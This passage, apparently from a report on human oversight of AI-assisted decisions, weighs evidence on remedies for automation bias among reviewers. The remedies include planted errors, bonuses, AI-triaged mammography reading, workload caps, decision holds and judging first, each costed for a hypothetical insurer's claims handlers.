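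Neither of these last two studies involved AI advice. Forecasters are also easier to score than claims handlers, because events eventually show whether they were right. If a householder accepts a wrongful refusal, the mistake never counts against the handler's score. The insurer can fill this gap by planting errors and having some files redone. It would need to judge handlers over many files, because the result on a single file can depend on luck rather than care.

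### Paying people to think for themselves

Money is another way to change what reviewers care about. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, start from the point that accepting an AI's answer is easy and checking it is work. In their model, a rational person who knows how accurate both she and the AI are will accept the AI's answer whenever

AI's chance of being right ≥ her chance of being right − effort ÷ (reward + penalty)

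Suppose a handler gains €2 from a correct decision, loses €3 from a wrong one, and finds checking a file as unpleasant as losing 50 cents. Being right rather than wrong is worth €5 to her, so checking is worthwhile only if it raises her chance of being right by more than 0.5 ÷ 5, or 10 percentage points. If she would be right 88 per cent of the time and the software is right 80 per cent of the time, checking adds only 8 points, so she will still defer to the software. She isn't biased, and better training about the software's accuracy would not change her mind.

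Holstein and colleagues tested two bonuses with 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. Participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and could accept the answer or classify the photograph themselves. One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they classified the photograph themselves. A third earned 3 pence, plus 6 more if they classified the photograph themselves when the AI was not confident.

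| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus when the AI was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Chose to classify, then gave the AI's answer | 17% | 45% | 32% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Images finished, out of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses changed behaviour a great deal but barely affected accuracy. When the bonus applied to every image, many people collected it by clicking "solve" and copying the AI's answer. An employer who judged the scheme by counting independent decisions would have wrongly considered it a success.

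The targeted bonus looks better, particularly on images that people usually judge more accurately than the AI. Accuracy on those images rose from 50 to 57 per cent, but I would be cautious about the overall gain of one percentage point.

With 60 people in each group, a difference of 0.09 standard deviations would ordinarily be hard to tell from chance, although it is significant in the paper's weighted test. People with the targeted bonus also found the work more demanding and finished fewer images. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 15 correct images per person in five minutes, compared with 16 without a bonus. The scheme pays nothing for checking an answer when the AI is confident, so it does little about mistakes the AI makes confidently.

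### Sending some cases to more people

The best field evidence for any remedy comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI support. In the second group, the AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* explains that one radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10.

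| | Standard double reading | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Radiologists' reading workload | – | 44% lower |

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, is the source of the workload and detection figures and also reports no significant increase in false positives. Workload fell because about 90 per cent of the mammograms went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Every 100 mammograms therefore needed about 110 readings instead of the 200 needed under double reading, or 45 per cent fewer.

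Some cancers would never have caused harm, so finding more of them is not always a benefit. Interval cancers, which appear between screenings, are a better test because they include the ones that radiologists missed. The trial's final report, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), therefore used them as its main outcome. The researchers had designed the trial to show that AI support was not meaningfully worse than double reading, and it did. The rates in the table come from HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026). The 12 per cent fall in the interval cancer rate was not statistically significant, as *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* points out, so "no worse, with far less work" is a safer summary than "fewer missed cancers".

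An insurer can learn from this design, but a radiologist read every mammogram, so MASAI provides no evidence for leaving low-risk cases unread. It compared AI-supported reading with reading by two radiologists, not with the AI alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists added to the AI. The AI also both sorted the mammograms and marked them, so the gains could have come from either or both.

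Results vary even within breast screening. The systematic review describes a Swedish trial in which detection rose by about 4 per cent when AI replaced one of two radiologists, and a Korean study in which detection rose by 13.8 per cent. The reviewers combined these results with MASAI's but advised against using the combined figure because the three studies addressed different questions. Programmes in Denmark and Germany also found more cancers with AI, though without random assignment. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* attributes the gains to the particular AI tool and how a clinic uses it in its workflow.

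Insurance differs from screening in three more important ways. Researchers can count missed cancers because they usually come to light, but a wrongful refusal may never be discovered. A refusal letter is also often the final decision, whereas a woman whom radiologists recall gets further tests before anyone treats her. Finally, an insurer saves money when it refuses a valid claim, while a hospital gains nothing by missing a cancer.

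Risk scores could still help an insurer that cannot read every file. In the earlier example, reviewers who read 1,200 of 7,200 files at random caught 36 of the day's 360 errors. If a risk score put half of the errors into the 1,200 files, the same reviewers would catch 108. They would still miss 252, including 180 in files they never read because the score had rated them as safe. The insurer would therefore need to set aside some reading time for randomly chosen files, to find out what kinds of error the score misses.

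### Caps, holds and judging first

Limiting how much each reviewer handles is an obvious response to fatigue. Screeners in the EU may examine X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, yet *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how their performance changes over time. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, cites a study of airport screeners whose detection rate began to fall after ten minutes when workload was high. It fell by only 2 per cent at first, then faster.

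A 20-minute limit may suit airports, but the insurer can't use it to decide how many files a reviewer should handle. It could find its own limit by comparing how often reviewers catch planted errors early and late in the day, and on busy and quiet days. If the catch rate falls sharply after the fortieth file, the insurer has a reason to cap the workload there. A cap chosen for administrative convenience may be too high to help, or so low that the insurer can't afford it.

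Delaying irreversible actions allows time to catch mistakes that a later review couldn't undo, though the case for it rests more on logic than on experiments. An insurer might wait two days before cancelling a policy, during which a handler reads the file and the customer can object. The delay can prevent a mistaken cancellation only if at least one of these checks is in place.

Asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI's answer has mixed results. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes an experiment in which 150 people in Spain judged whether defendants were guilty, with help from an AI that gave wrong assessments. They were more accurate when they made their own judgement before seeing the AI's. But when the AI failed, the physicians who classified heart sounds did worse if they had judged first. Because the Spanish experiment concerned wrong assessments,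 it can't show whether judging first makes people reject correct ones.

The right remedy may depend on how reviewers go wrong. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) distinguish people who follow a system without looking at contrary evidence from people who look at it and follow the system anyway. A handler who never opens the plumber's report may need more time or a smaller caseload, while one who reads it and still trusts the software needs a reason to doubt the software. For the second group, they propose tools that challenge the user's reasoning or present grounds for rejecting the output. Their argument is philosophical, so an organisation that tries such tools should measure the catch rate and the false override rate before and after.

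### Official advice and what reviewers want

In September 2025, the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, published *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, with advice on many of these remedies. The document acknowledges that adding a person does not in itself improve outcomes and calls for oversight to be designed using evidence, but the evidence for its own suggestions is uneven.

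| Suggestion | Evidence that decisions improve |
|---|---|
| Plant errors to keep reviewers alert | Good evidence that it measures performance at airports; laboratory evidence that it improves detection of similar errors |
| Show reviewers examples of the system's failures in training | Some; in the flight simulator, training reduced one kind of error but not the other |
| Have reviewers judge first | Mixed |
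| Have a second person check | Depends on whether the two make different mistakes |
| Review a sample of decisions | Finds faults in the system, but only after the decisions have taken effect |
| Explain the system's output | Mostly discouraging for catching errors |
| Stop the system outside its intended conditions | Hard limits blocked most of Citigroup's mistaken orders; few controlled tests |

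The EDPS is more confident about threat image projection than the airport research justifies. It says the feedback reinforces learning, but Becker and colleagues concluded that planted targets help mainly by making targets seem more common. The EDPS is suitably careful about sampling, warning that people outside the sample may suffer errors that nobody notices. It suggests checking more cases where the risk is high and making sure the sample covers different groups.

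The most worrying evidence the EDPS cites is a study by Gaudeul and colleagues of 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from a discriminatory AI and others from a fairer one. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. More time and a better interface would not help a reviewer who believes her employer wants the biased answer.

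In the workshops on AI grading described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Those who tried to check everything found it frustrating and ineffective. Participants asked for a clear role, insight into what the AI does well and badly, a meaningful part in the work, and contact with colleagues. The researchers turned these requests into twelve considerations for designing review screens, but did not test whether screens designed this way lead to better decisions.

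Some of the requests fit the evidence. Knowing where the AI fails should help people direct their attention, and the pilots who felt accountable made fewer errors. Contact with colleagues is safer if reviewers decide separately and talk afterwards.

### What the remedies cost

None of these changes is free, and the organisation that chooses them does not always pay.

| Remedy | Time and money | Who bears the cost |
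|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | At 3 per cent of 120 daily files, about 13 minutes per handler, plus the work of preparing realistic cases | The insurer, and customers who wait slightly longer |
| Accountability for results | Experienced staff to redo files: 30 hours for 300 files at six minutes each | The insurer, and handlers if the scores are unreliable |
| Bonus for independent work | The bonus itself, and about 7 per cent fewer cases in the experiment | The employer, and staff who find the work more tiring |
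| Second reader for the riskiest tenth | 10 per cent more readings if one person reads every case now; a saving if two do | The insurer, or nobody |
| Cap of 60 six-minute files a day | 120 reviewers instead of 20 for 7,200 files | The insurer if it hires; customers if it lets the queue grow |
| Hold on 1 per cent of 7,200 daily decisions | About seven hours of reading a day at six minutes each | The insurer, and customers if the hold delays something they need |
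| Judging first | About a third more time per case in the timed medicine puzzles | The insurer, or reviewers if their targets stay the same |

The saving in Sweden came from replacing a second radiologist who was already part of the process. An insurer with one hurried handler per file has no second reviewer to replace, so better review will probably cost it money.

Reading each file carefully may be worth the money. Suppose a careful six-minute reading costs €3 in wages, 5 per cent of recommended refusals are wrong, and careful reading catches 30 percentage points more of them than skimming does. Reading 100 files then costs €300 and prevents 1.5 wrongful refusals, at €200 each, ignoring correct refusals that the reviewer wrongly overturns. If the average wrongful refusal leaves a householder €5,000 out of pocket, careful reading costs far less than the losses it prevents.

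The insurer, however, pays both the €200 and the €5,000 claim that it would otherwise have refused. The remedy that protects customers best therefore also costs the insurer most, unless householders appeal often enough or a regulator or court makes wrongful refusals expensive.
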